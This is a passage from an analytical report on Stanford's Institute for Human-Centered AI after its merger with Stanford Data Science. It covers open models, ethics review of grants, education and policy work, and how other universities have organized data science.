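Stanford doesn't employ Marin's full-time engineers either. In 2025 the project joined Open Athena, a nonprofit that tries to bring the most advanced AI to academic researchers. Hall had concluded that one full-time person with borrowed machines could go no further, and within about a year Marin had ten full-time staff. This is good evidence for Landay's view that large AI projects need professional engineers. It is a less encouraging sign of Stanford's ability to keep them, although Marin left well before the merger and the merged institute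 might do better.

Marin's openness took time to attract much outside work. In October 2026 the project released Snowball, a model with 67 billion parameters. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes it as the first Marin release with substantial contributions from researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena. Two of those researchers were at Berkeley and one was at a German supercomputing center. The team made more than 100 post-trained versions and published a map of how they were related. The released version descends from a chain of 14 models.

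Fully open models still seem to be somewhat lower in quality. Feuer puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, and reports that good public data for reinforcement learning, an important part of post-training, is scarce. Companies can buy such data or make their own.

### Checking science with AI

Marin is a computer science project, but Landay's commitment covers every field, as does the work of CORES, the open science center that HAI inherited from SDS. CORES held a symposium on AI and scientific reproducibility on 29 April 2026, five days before Stanford announced the merger. More than 200 people attended, and Stanford Data Science's *CORES Symposium 2026* (2026) lists Landay and the center's director, the psychologist Russell Poldrack, as giving opening remarks.

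In an interview with Stanford Report, Poldrack said that AI makes it much faster to repeat published work. The political scientist Yiqing Xu gave a talk on using AI to replicate studies on a large scale. AI also helps with "multiverse analysis", in which researchers analyze one dataset in many reasonable ways to see whether the conclusion holds. For example, if a study finds that a training program raises wages, researchers could repeat the analysis with different definitions of wages, different age groups and different ways of handling missing answers. Running 200 versions used to take so long that few people tried it.

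These uses make openness more valuable, because an AI agent needs a study's data, and preferably its code, to rerun the study in an afternoon.

Poldrack was less confident about using AI to do new science. AI tools can produce far more work than people can review. Most scientists have no formal training in software engineering, so they may not notice when generated code gives a wrong answer. Poldrack also warned that developers train AI systems to give answers people like, but scientists need correct answers. The computer scientist Ludwig Schmidt described a new test of how well AI agents do scientific work. Such tests will help, but scientists will still have to check results in their own fields.

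Stanford's specialists disagree with the popular idea that science has a "reproducibility crisis". They argue that science is noisier and more complicated than researchers had realized, and that the answer is to report methods and analyses fully, according to Stanford Report (2026). This seems sensible, because when two honest studies disagree, complete records let others find out why without assuming that somebody cheated.

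### Misuse, privacy and secrecy

The most serious objection to open models is that some people will use them to do harm. A company can block a customer who asks a closed model for help with a cyberattack, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) accepts both points, although the company releases open-weight models itself. It proposes testing each model for dangerous abilities, looking for ways to remove them without making the model less capable in general, and widening access in stages so that defenders have time to prepare.

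Supporters of openness worry more about who controls the technology. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) backed calls for the United States to develop more open models. According to Mozilla, Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

For a model like Snowball, the benefits of release almost certainly outweigh the risks, because anyone who wants to misuse a model can already download a better one. That argument weakens as Marin's models get closer to the most capable ones, which was the goal of the 535-billion-parameter run. A staged release is also harder for a team that has promised to publish everything, because it has less freedom to hold back the weights if a late test goes badly. Landay didn't explain in May how HAI would decide that a model was too dangerous to release.

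Privacy also limits openness. Work on healthcare delivery, Landay's example, depends on patient records, which HAI can't publish. Removing names is often not enough to protect patients' identities. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan showed in his doctoral research that there are fundamental limits to how well anyone can hide the identities of people in a dataset. A model trained on private records can also reveal parts of them, so its weights may have to stay private too.

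Researchers in this position can still publish their code and methods, along with invented records in the same format as the real data so others can test the software. Approved outsiders can repeat the analysis on the real data inside a secure system. This is a reasonable compromise, but it isn't open data, and readers without approval must trust those who have it.

Besides privacy law, a community's wish to control its data is a good reason to limit access. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models under a license that lets communities keep control of the recordings they provided. Landay wants to build AI with different communities, so the institute will have to accept that some of them don't want their data open to everyone.

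Companies may want to keep research secret for commercial reasons. HAI requires visiting company researchers to make their results public, but donors and partners can agree to different terms. *Stanford's big AI bet* (2026), an opinion piece in The Stanford Daily, asked the university to require transparency in its deals with industry and to keep corporate interests out of academic decisions. Publishing the terms of each deal would let outsiders see whether a partner could delay or block a paper.

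Some companies, however, benefit from openness. Google lent Marin its chips and promoted the results on its blogs, and Nvidia sells more chips when more people can train models. Stanford will probably find it easier to stay open with partners like these than with a company whose main product is a closed model.

### How open the companies are

Stanford researchers help produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on openness using 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they disclose a model's size or the source of its training data. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies, and their average score was 41 out of 100, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

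| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| xAI | 14 |
| Midjourney | 14 |

The average score fell by 17 points from 2024, partly because the researchers raised the standard for several indicators. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Amazon, Google and OpenAI were among six companies that earned no points for basic information about their models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks.

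DeepSeek and Alibaba release their weights but still scored below average. The five companies with open weights had a higher average score than the eight without, but IBM's 95 raises the average of such a small group a good deal.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scores OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which the companies have since replaced. The scores are therefore a better guide to a company's disclosure habits than to its current products.

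The index's researchers also have ties to the industry they score, since HAI's company program has involved both IBM and Google. IBM ranked first, but Google scored zero for basic model information, so these ties don't seem to have secured good scores. One researcher, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discloses this and states that the team had already finalized the scores.

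Landay's contrast between open universities and closed companies mostly holds for the companies with the most advanced models, but IBM shows that a company can choose to disclose a lot. The index doesn't score universities, but HAI could fairly test its own commitment to openness by applying the same indicators to the models its researchers train.

### An aim without a published rule

So far, openness at the merged institute appears to be a stated aim. Neither the announcement nor the May interview mentions a written HAI rule requiring researchers to release their code, data or models, or who would grant exceptions. Stanford's long-standing university-wide policy restricts secret research, including by HAI's professors, but a professor can still publish a paper without releasing the code.

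Releasing code, data and models should be the default, but a rule without exceptions would be a mistake, given the problems with patient records and dangerous models. Researchers who want an exception should have to give a public reason. HAI could attach that condition to its grants and to large reservations on Marlowe, since it controls both.

It has less influence over careers, which depend mostly on the departments. Poldrack argued that science won't change unless universities change how they hire and promote people. Zach Chandler, CORES's director of open scholarship, represents Stanford in a national group working on this.

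## Human-centered design, education and policy work

Landay judges whether a project is human-centered by how people design it, not by whether its purpose is good. In McKinsey's *The case for human-centered AI*, he argues that a team can set out to improve hospitals or schools and still fail if it starts from the technology instead of the people who will live with it.

One of Landay's examples is the hundreds of models that AI experts built in 2020 to diagnose COVID or predict which patients were at risk. A team led by the epidemiologist Laure Wynants assessed 232 of them and found none fit for clinical use and only two worth developing further, The Stanford Daily reported from an HAI conference in 2022. The example shows that tools built for a good cause can still fail. It is weaker evidence for Landay's design method, because better data and stricter testing might have fixed some of the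 models without changing who took part in the design.

### Three levels of design

Landay wants teams to design for users, communities and society from the start of a project. In user-centered design, teams consider the needs and abilities of the people who operate a system and improve it by testing versions with them. In community-centered design, they also involve other affected people early, according to Stanford HAI's *“AI For Good” Isn’t Good Enough* (2024). In society-centered design, they consider what would happen if the system succeeded and spread.

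According to Stanford HAI's *About*, computer vision researchers have developed a system that monitors intensive-care patients on video around the clock and helps doctors notice early signs of delirium, a state of sudden confusion.

Designers could work with the doctors and nurses who use such a system to learn who should receive an alert, what it should say, and how many false alarms a nurse will put up with before ignoring every alert. This could produce a monitor that is accurate and easy to use.

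At the community level, the team would also talk to people who appear on the video but don't use the system. A patient may be too confused to agree to filming, relatives may want privacy at the bedside, and nurses may fear that managers will use the recordings to judge how fast they work. Testing the alert screen probably wouldn't reveal these concerns. The team might respond to them by blurring faces, deleting video within hours or banning its use in staff discipline.

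At the level of society, the team would consider what might happen if most hospitals used the monitor. Administrators might cut night staff because a camera monitors patients, or the system might work worse for patients who are rare in its training data. Hospitals might prevent more delirium by spending the same money on nurses.

Landay makes a similar point about self-driving cars. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Design and Develop Human-Centered AI?* (2022), he cites a Texas study predicting that the cars would worsen congestion as people moved farther from work, and asks whether the money should go to public transportation instead. The table lists this example alongside the hospital monitor and another of Landay's examples, an office building that senses and responds to stress.

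| Level | Self-driving car | Building with sensors | Hospital monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Driver | Residents and managers | Doctors and nurses |
| Community | Pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers | Visitors, delivery workers, food vendors outside | Patients, relatives, other staff |
| Society | The city or region | Who gets access to such buildings | Staffing and fairness across hospitals |

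The building example comes from Landay's own research. In slides for a student lecture with the same title as the talk, Landay (2024) describes a laboratory experiment with 412 people in which natural materials and windows reduced stress. The next step was to measure well-being with sensors and personal devices. The team made its studies opt-in and worked on data security, but Landay told the students that this was "only user-centered". These measures did nothing for a delivery worker who walks into the building, or for someone with a disability they would rather not disclose.

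Consulting more people may not produce agreement. In design workshops on technology for older adults, one participant wanted doctors, nurses, building security, family and friends to have different degrees of access to personal information. Another proposed a device in the doorway that would count a caregiver's money on the way in and out, to catch theft. The device would protect the older person by searching the caregiver, who is also part of the community. Someone still has to decide between their interests, and the three levels don't provide a rule for doing so.

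Leaving people out of the design process can also cause problems. Jodi Forlizzi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, studied automation in hospitality with the labor union Unite Here. After a casino replaced its bartenders with machines, cocktail servers complained of slow service, poor drinks and smaller tips. The servers used the machines most often, or at least worked closest to them, and a few conversations with them could have revealed most of these problems.

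Human-centered design is hardest to put into practice at the level of society. A team can test a screen with ten nurses, but it has to forecast how a technology will affect a country, and forecasts about new technology are often wrong. Landay said in 2022 that the field was in the "early days" of finding the right design processes, and said much the same in 2025, according to MBZUAI's *Reimagining AI design for a more human-centered future* (2025), an account of a talk at an AI university in Abu Dhabi.

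HAI has since developed a framework for human-centered research. In its 2025 call for seed grant proposals, it said it was working on one. In the 2026 call, it asked applicants what relation, "if any", their approach had to the framework, so they can still win a grant without using it. The ethics review that HAI attaches to the same grants is a much firmer requirement.

### The Ethics and Society Review

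American universities already have institutional review boards (IRBs) to check that research on people protects its participants, but under federal rules they are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the results. A project that trains a model on existing data may have no participants, so many boards decline to review it, even if the model could later help a government track dissidents.

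Stanford researchers created the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to fill this gap. Its main innovation is its timing. Journals and conferences that ask about ethics do so when the research is finished, and voluntary advice reaches only people who want it. The ESR comes before the money. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe how it worked in its first year:

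1. Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal. It describes risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then gives principles for reducing those risks and the design decisions that follow from them.
2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and forwards the ones it would like to fund.
3. At least two professors read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. Applicants see the comments but not the rating.
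4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which applicants must respond. They may revise their plans more than once.
5. The panel sends HAI a recommendation, and HAI makes the final decision.

The second half of the statement corrected a problem with early versions, in which researchers tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. They now have to say what they will do about the risk.

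In one case, six professors in computer science, education and psychology proposed AI tutors. The panel asked whose data the team would collect, whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with diverse groups, and work with experts on educational equity throughout the project.

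The outcome was less convincing for a project on sensing stress at work. The panel worried that employers or repressive governments would use the technology for surveillance. After a meeting and a written exchange, the researchers promised to explain in every paper the privacy features of their design and why they mattered. That is better than nothing, but an employer that wants to monitor its staff can ignore those explanations.

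### Does the review work?

In that first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six large and 35 small. It asked all six large teams and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns. It eventually supported every project, though at least one panelist had wanted to veto several.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the researchers behind the 35 small grants and received responses from 23 of the projects. They also interviewed 16 researchers from 15 projects. All the survey respondents were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. *Ethics and society review*, the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure.

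In interviews, only four of the 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made, and two of them described the changes as significant. One engineering group considered making privacy its main research question. Six others were too early in their projects to name a change but expected the review to shape their work. Five thought the review had changed nothing, and one had already collected the data that the panel was worried about.

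The best evidence that doesn't rely on researchers' self-reports is that panelists raised at least one new ethical issue for 26 of the 35 small projects, including most of those they approved without asking for a response. The table shows how many of the 35 proposals raised each of the most common concerns, and how many times the panel added it.

| Concern | In researchers' statements | Added by the panel |
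|---|---|---|
| Poor representation in data or among participants | 18 | 6 |
| Matters that an IRB should handle | 14 | 6 |
| Affected people missing from design or deployment | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse by other people | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

Researchers readily considered who was missing from their data, a familiar problem in AI. They were less likely to ask which groups the finished system might hurt, and the panel often raised that question. This is roughly the difference between user-centered and community-centered design, and it suggests that review by someone from another field is useful.

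The evaluation has serious limits, most of which Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't measure researchers' attitudes before the review or use a comparison group. Some people had applied for the grant because they liked the idea of an ethics review. Every researcher in the survey also led a project that HAI wanted to fund, which probably made them view the process more favorably. The people who designed the review also evaluated it, with support from HAI, although they brought in outsiders to conduct the interviews. Nobody followed the projects long enough to find out whether they did less harm.

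One engineer found the last round of questions "a little bit like busy work" and couldn't see how the review differed from an IRB review. Other researchers wanted to know how serious each problem was, because a list of possible harms doesn't show which to deal with first.

Opinions also differed on how much power the panel should have. Most survey respondents thought it should be able to reject an especially unethical proposal. But a medical researcher doubted that the ESR should have much authority, because it would face no consequences for approving something harmful, as an IRB does. Bernstein and colleagues answer the worry about academic freedom by noting that researchers can look for money elsewhere. This is a fair reply, but it also means that a team with a dangerous project and another funder can avoid the review.

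### The review since the merger

The merged institute has kept the Ethics and Society Review (ESR). Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, whose deadline fell three months after the merger announcement, invites data science projects, among others, and requires a one-page ESR statement with every proposal. The ESR's founders reported interest from data science as early as 2021.

The requirement itself is not new. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* had it too, and Waeiss, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Response to NSF’s Request for Information on Research Ethics*, drew on five years of running the review for HAI's research grants. (HAI's own timeline dates the pilot to 2021, but the interviews about its first round began in December 2020.)

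HAI may have changed how it selects proposals. In the first year, it judged merit before the panel saw a proposal, and an engineer worried that funding would one day depend on a weighted score of scientific merit and social good. The 2026 call's selection criteria include the ESR's recommendations and the project's likely benefit to "our planet, our nations, our communities". HAI doesn't describe a weighted score, but social good is now openly part of the decision. That seems right for an institute with this mission, as long as reviewers don't punish researchers for being honest about risks.

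Stanford HAI's *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics*, a joint program with the Hoover Institution, Stanford's public policy center, requires only an ethics statement of one to three paragraphs. The ESR also applies only to grants, so a professor who pays for a project with outside money can apparently use HAI's other resources without it. Extending the review to large runs on Marlowe would be sensible, since there are few of them and they produce the institute's most powerful models.

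Landay thinks outside review isn't enough. Companies often have a safety team check a product just before release, he says, when there is pressure to ship it and the team lacks the standing to stop it. He would put social scientists and ethicists on the project from the beginning. The ESR has more leverage than a company's safety team because it reviews projects before they are funded. But its panelists go back to their own work once they approve a project, while an ethicist on the team would still be there when the design changed.

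### Education

The second of HAI's three areas of work is transforming education. In May, Landay said the institute was working with the Stanford Accelerator for Learning, a campus organization for education research, on how people will learn and how teachers will evaluate them, from school through adult life. HAI wants to know which knowledge and skills people will need as AI changes work, and which AI systems help them learn.

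The most ambitious part of the plan is to use Stanford's courses as a testbed and track students until well after they graduate. Long studies are valuable because a student with a chatbot may hand in better essays this term but write worse ones in five years, and a study that ended with the term would show only the improvement. But Stanford students are an unusual group, so the results may not apply to a community college or a struggling high school. HAI has described the plan but will not have results on graduates for years.

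Landay has worked on educational technology. In his Smart Primer project, children read a story and must complete learning activities to advance it. In a trial in China, his team gave foreigners language flash cards based on their location, so someone in a taxi learned how to talk to the driver. Landay is very optimistic about AI tutors in the long run, but expected about five difficult years first while schools decided what to ban, what to allow and how to grade.

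In 2020, HAI also launched Embedded EthiCS with Stanford's Computer Science Department and the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. The program puts ethics lessons into other courses throughout a degree instead of relying on one ethics course at the end, an idea Landay says Stanford borrowed from Harvard.

However, HAI doesn't run either of Stanford's two biggest recent efforts on AI in education. The first is a $10 million provost-funded program to rethink undergraduate majors. From the winter quarter of 2027, departments can apply for up to $750,000 over one or two years, according to Stanford Report's *Stanford invests $10 million to rethink majors for the AI age* (2026). The undergraduate education office manages the program with the Accelerator for Learning and the AI Meets Education at Stanford (AIMES) initiative.

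Departments have to look at the whole major, from the first course to the final project, and decide what students should be able to do without AI as well as with it. In an interview for *$10 million grant set to aid curriculum changes amid AI rise* (Weiner, 2026), Jay Hamilton, the vice provost in charge, compared working without AI to "building a muscle" and argued that a student who has learned to write will be better at editing what a chatbot writes. His argument is sound, and it is a good reason to plan by department. If each professor decides alone, a student could use AI in every course and never learn to work without it, or be taught the same skill in four different courses.

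HAI has a personal tie to the program through Michele Elam, an English professor who co-leads AIMES and is a senior fellow at HAI. But HAI does not make the formal decisions, which fits the limits on its authority over teaching.

The second effort is a set of contracts for AI tools. In June 2026 University IT announced that all faculty, students and staff would have free access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Edu, Google's Gemini Enterprise and Anthropic's Claude through the summer of 2027. *Stanford cements deals with AI tools, sparking criticism* (Schmidt, 2026) reports that about 1,800 faculty and 15,000 students had used the tools by late November. Those figures count people who have signed in, so they are weak evidence of how often people use the tools or what they use them for.

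Stanford's main argument for paying for AI tools is fairness. A university committee on AI concluded in January that this would help students who couldn't afford the tools, and many research groups were already buying their own. Critics on the faculty worry that the contracts will make students more dependent on AI. A computer science professor told Schmidt that universities exist to pass on knowledge and, more importantly, the ability to create it.

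Daniel Edelstein, who directs Stanford's undergraduate program in civic and liberal education, replied that students can get these tools anyway, so the university may as well offer good ones. His own program bans technology in class, so a university can buy the tools and still keep them out of a classroom. That seems a reasonable compromise, though it leaves the difficult work to individual teachers.

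There is little evidence of opposition at Stanford. Schmidt quotes one critic by name, and the complaint that administrators failed to consult the faculty comes from the University of California, which has its own contract with OpenAI. It would be more useful to know whether students with free access to the tools learn more or less than they did before. HAI's planned long-term study could help answer that, if it starts soon enough to include students who began college without them.

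### Measuring AI

HAI's best-known publication is the AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI. The first edition appeared in 2017, two years before the institute opened. A small staff and a steering committee compile it from their own research and from other organizations' data on subjects such as scientific papers, investment, job advertisements, new laws, public opinion and AI systems' scores on standard tests. Policymakers and journalists use it because they can find all of this in one place.

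The 2026 edition found that AI experts are mostly optimistic about the technology and that the general public is much less so, the public broadcaster KQED reported in April. Experts may know more about what AI can do, or they may be more hopeful because their careers depend on it. Both are probably true, and it is hard to tell from a survey how much each matters.

An index depends on the quality of its sources. Benchmarks, the standard tests that rank AI models, often don't measure what they're supposed to, according to Stanford research that Stanford Report covered in 2026. If a test of "reasoning" mostly rewards memory, a chart of rising reasoning scores is misleading, however carefully the staff compiled it. Counts of papers or dollars are less prone to this problem but are also less informative about what AI can do. HAI now describes a "science of AI measurement", with methods the whole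 field could use, as part of its work on openness.

HAI also publishes work that relies more on expert judgment than the AI Index, whose figures readers can check against their sources. In November 2026, HAI presented the third report from AI100, a long-running study of AI and its effects. The report concluded that AI had advanced faster than expected and that governance had not kept up.

### AI and jobs

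The Digital Economy Lab, which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson started when he joined HAI in 2020, tracks how AI is changing the labor market. In its best-known study of the subject, from August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used the payroll company ADP's monthly records for millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared employment across age groups and occupations. They accounted for changes that affected a whole firm, because a company in trouble may lay people off for reasons unrelated to AI.

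Since generative AI came into wide use in late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. The affected occupations included software development and customer service. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and didn't appear where they mainly use it to assist workers.

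The pattern is what one would expect if AI can replace what graduates learn from textbooks more easily than what people learn on the job. But the study isn't an experiment, so something else that affected young workers in these occupations could explain part of the decline. For example, technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar result when they left those companies out, which makes this explanation less likely. Their data end in mid-2025, and AI has become far more capable since then.

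The study matters for HAI because the institute's founding principle is that AI should augment people, not replace them. It suggests that the difference between these uses shows up in employment, and that good intentions at universities haven't stopped employers from using AI to replace people. Brynjolfsson has argued that companies are mistaken to think they can gain from AI only by cutting labor costs.

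Other HAI researchers study the same question inside companies. Melissa Valentine, who now leads the institute's lab on AI in organizations, spent time at a Silicon Valley fashion company whose buyers had a new AI tool for predicting sales. She found that the buyers worked closely with the data scientists and used the tool to test their own theories about what would sell. Unlike payroll records, this kind of research can explain why a tool helps in one office and replaces people in another, though a study of one company can't show what is typical.

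### Teaching Congress

HAI launched its Congressional Boot Camp in 2022. It brings congressional staff from both parties to Stanford for a few days of classes on how AI works and how it could affect the economy, security and society. These staff draft bills and brief the members who vote on them. In 2023 HAI also worked with the White House to develop a series of AI courses for federal employees.

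It is hard to tell whether such courses change decisions because, as with SDS's fellowships, the people who attend may already have been well informed.

The clearest case of HAI's influence in Washington is the National AI Research Resource, the public computing program that HAI's leaders want Congress to fund fully. HAI proposed it in 2019, Stanford scholars published a blueprint in 2021, and the government has since started a version of it. HAI was early and specific, but other people wanted the program too, so HAI can't claim all the credit.

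Advice on research policy has had mixed results. The White House agreed with HAI's scholars about large teams but not about housing them in universities. Waeiss and colleagues urged the National Science Foundation to promote ethical reflection in its grants, though this advice does not by itself change the agency's rules.

Work with state governments may produce results sooner. Stanford researchers used AI to scan 500 million words of state law and found that requirements for officials to file reports had grown enormously. They are now giving governments a tool to find and remove outdated requirements. Success would be easy to measure by counting how many requirements legislators repeal.

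### Whose views reach government?

HAI takes money from AI companies and teaches the people who may regulate them. The AI Index has a similar problem, since its steering committee has included industry figures such as Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Critics of arrangements like these usually worry that industry shapes what seems normal, not that professors repeat a company's talking points. An instructor might say nothing false but spend an hour on how to help American AI companies compete and ten minutes on whether to restrict them.

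Elam made a related point about technology companies in education. "The coercion of tech in shaping your decisions is often invisible," she said in an interview for *Saying hi to HAI*, an opinion piece by a high school student (Srinivasan, 2026). Srinivasan argues that HAI avoids this problem by "cutting out the corporate middleman". That is too generous, because HAI's corporate members can steer part of their fees to research they like.

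A better defense is that without universities, congressional staff would rely more on lobbyists to learn about AI, and lobbyists have a far more direct interest in the outcome. Stanford researchers also still publish findings that companies won't like. In 2026 they reported that only 9% of data brokers follow California's privacy law, that the social network X promotes provocative posts over ones that match users' stated values, and that AI companions may make vulnerable people lonelier.

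The defense is fairly convincing for HAI's research but less so for its teaching, because outsiders can read its papers but can't attend its classes. HAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing the Boot Camp's full program each year, along with every speaker's financial ties to AI companies.

Universities also have interests of their own. HAI's most consistent requests to Washington have been for public computing and large academic teams, both of which would bring money to universities like Stanford. These requests may well be good policy, but staff are unlikely to hear the case against them in a class taught by professors.

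## How other universities organize AI and data science

Landay called the institute "a new model for how a university organizes AI and data science" in Stanford HAI's merger announcement. In an interview Stanford HAI published the same day, he said no other university matched Stanford's combination of breadth and depth in AI, data science and the disciplines they touch.

The claim about depth is a matter of judgment. On breadth, Landay listed engineering, medicine, business, law, the social sciences and the humanities, all of which Harvard also has. The "new model" claim is easier to test, because other universities have been reorganizing AI and data science for more than a decade.

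### Twenty earlier centers

Katz's 2018 survey covered data science centers at 20 American universities. Katz interviewed most of the centers' leaders for an hour each between December 2016 and June 2018, and added information from websites and a short questionnaire. The sample wasn't random, because two foundations that had funded three of the centers suggested the first names and participants suggested more.

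Eighteen of the 20 centers were outside any single department or school. A professor led each center (two had a pair of co-directors), and nine also had an executive director from outside the faculty. Committees of professors oversaw most of the centers. The merged HAI has a similar structure, with Landay as faculty director and Wald as executive director.

Universities had given faculty positions to 13 of the centers. Because the centers couldn't grant tenure, they shared these professors with departments, and the departments usually had more power. At MIT, for example, professors split their time equally between the institute and a department, but the department had more say over tenure because it could take on a professor who left the institute, while the institute couldn't take on one who left the department. Boston University first asked a committee chosen by the provost to find new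 professors. That worked poorly, so it let departments nominate candidates and soon recruited three.

Twelve centers employed data scientists or software engineers. Boston University hired nine engineers within a year, expecting research grants to pay their salaries later. The University of Washington paid its data scientists relatively well and let them lead their own grants. When Katz asked center leaders how they would spend 50% more money, they gave the largest share, 26%, to technical staff. Landay's wish for more professional staff was therefore common among data science directors eight years before the merger.

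The University of Michigan's institute has already tried large teams. It spent more than $10 million on nine projects that involved 75 professors and 79 students and postdocs, or about 17 people per project, and then planned to switch to seed grants of $75,000. This is the closest precedent for Landay's teams, and it isn't encouraging, though Katz doesn't explain the change and the institute may have run short of money.

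Some of Katz's findings are relevant to what makes a center last, though Katz doesn't offer a theory of it. Most universities paid for roughly the first five years and then expected a center to support itself. Only two, Washington and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had promised money for the foreseeable future. Planners at Michigan State University looked at centers elsewhere, concluded that they were short-lived and created a department instead, although it cost more and risked cutting data science off from other fields. Leaders most often advised involving the rest of the university in designing the center.

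Several of these centers have since become or joined more permanent organizations that teach degree students. The University of Virginia's institute is now a school with its own degrees, and it is looking for its next dean, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Committee Named to Lead Search for Next Dean*. Berkeley's institute belongs to a college, and New York University's center has become a department in a new school. Stanford also moved its data science program into a larger body, but that body can't award degrees.

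### Berkeley's college

The University of California, Berkeley ran a division of computing and data science for five years before turning it into a college. The regents, the university's governing board, approved the change in May 2023, creating the campus's first new college in 50 years, according to Piedmont Exedra's *UC Regents create first new college at UC Berkeley in 50 years* (2023).

UC Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society houses ten degree programs. Its three undergraduate majors were expected to produce more than 1,250 graduates a year. The plan in the University of California Office of the President's *Establishment of a College of Computing, Data Science, and Society* (2023) included the equivalent of 124.8 full-time faculty positions, none created for the college. Of these, 96.8 were in Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences, a department the college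 shares with the College of Engineering.

The University of California's Academic Senate, through which the faculty review proposals for new colleges, was worried about that department. *Review of Proposal for UC Berkeley College of Computing, Data Science* (Cochran, 2023) sets out the objections. With two deans over the department, it might be unclear which one decided on promotions, budgets or student complaints. The data science major had no professors of its own, and the shared department would have three-quarters of the college's faculty votes, so it could end up controlling what data science students learned. Reviewers also objected that the college had "Society" in its name but seemed to have no faculty who specialized in it.

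The proposers replied that they couldn't foresee exactly how the college would change research, but they could build an organization to support the change. For "Society", they pointed to Berkeley's School of Information, which already combined computing with the humanities and social sciences, and to planned hires in AI and inequality.

One Senate committee approved the proposal by nine votes to none, with one abstention, and another voted unanimously to send it back. On 29 March 2023 the Senate's Academic Council endorsed the college on eight conditions, to be met by 30 September. The conditions included a detailed agreement between the two deans, a faculty vote in each unit that would join and a faculty executive committee. The regents approved the college seven weeks later, before that deadline. The Office of the President told them that the proposal had gone through every required review,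 but its paper doesn't mention the conditions.

By then the School of Information was only going to be affiliated with the college, though the Senate's reviewers had expected it to move in. UC Berkeley College of Computing, Data Science, and Society's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) doesn't list the school among the college's departments, programs and institutes. So the school, which was the proposers' best answer to the objection about "Society," seems to have ended up largely outside the college.

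Jennifer Chayes, who led the division from 2019, is still dean of the college, which now also has research institutes for new materials, biomedicine and the environment. In June 2026, Construction Owners' *UC Berkeley’s New Computing Hub Nears Opening* (2026) reported that builders had finished the college's 367,270-square-foot building, which is more than twice the size of Stanford's CoDa building.

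The main difficulty for Berkeley's college is teaching so many students. The proposal warned that without new donations for teaching, Berkeley would have to cut the number of computer science and data science graduates by more than 500 a year. One reviewer was "astonished" by this. Another, the Stanford professor James Zou, noted that the college would have one of the highest ratios of students to faculty on campus. HAI has no majors to staff, which is an advantage for an institute that wants its professors to spend their time on research.

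### Schools made from existing parts

New York University (NYU) announced its Courant Institute School of Mathematics, Computing, and Data Science in November 2025. The school combines the mathematics department, the Center for Data Science and an enlarged computer science department, whose professors hold joint appointments in the engineering school. According to Courant Institute (2025), the data science center becomes a department that can grant tenure. The school offers graduate degrees, but students who were already majoring in these subjects still graduate through NYU's older schools, Washington Square News (2025) reported. Denis Zorin, who directed NYU's AI initiative, was named dean in July 2026, according to Courant Institute (2026).

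NYU says the plan came out of months of consultation with faculty in all three groups. Professors had been discussing it publicly since February 2025, so the claim is plausible.

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) is a closer parallel to Stanford because it merged two neighboring schools of similar standing, its data science school and its School of Information and Library Science, which is about 95 years old. The new School of Data and Information Sciences opened on 1 July 2026 under Stanley Ahalt, who had been dean of the data science school, according to Egerstedt's *Carolina’s School of Data and Information Sciences launches* (2026). Two of the library school's professors had already helped develop core data science courses, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *Collaboration is key for Carolina’s newest school* (2026).

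UNC had tried something similar in 2020, when a committee proposed a school that would combine library science with computer science and statistics. The library faculty pulled out late in the process and the plan collapsed. Gary Marchionini, then the library school's dean, told The Assembly, in an article published by INDY Week, that the groups disagreed about how to judge a professor's success. His school employed storytellers and archivists as well as computing specialists, and its standards were much broader than those of the technical departments. There were also questions about governance and how to pay graduate students.

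The second attempt was faster and much more secretive. *UNC Schools of Data Science and Information Science to Merge* (Price, 2025) reports that faculty in both schools learned of the decision on 8 October 2025, a day before the public did. INDY Week describes emails showing that the two deans had shared the plan with only a small group for weeks. Chapelboro's *UNC Combining Library Science, Data Science Schools Into New Entity* reports a local blog's claim that nobody had consulted the faculty.

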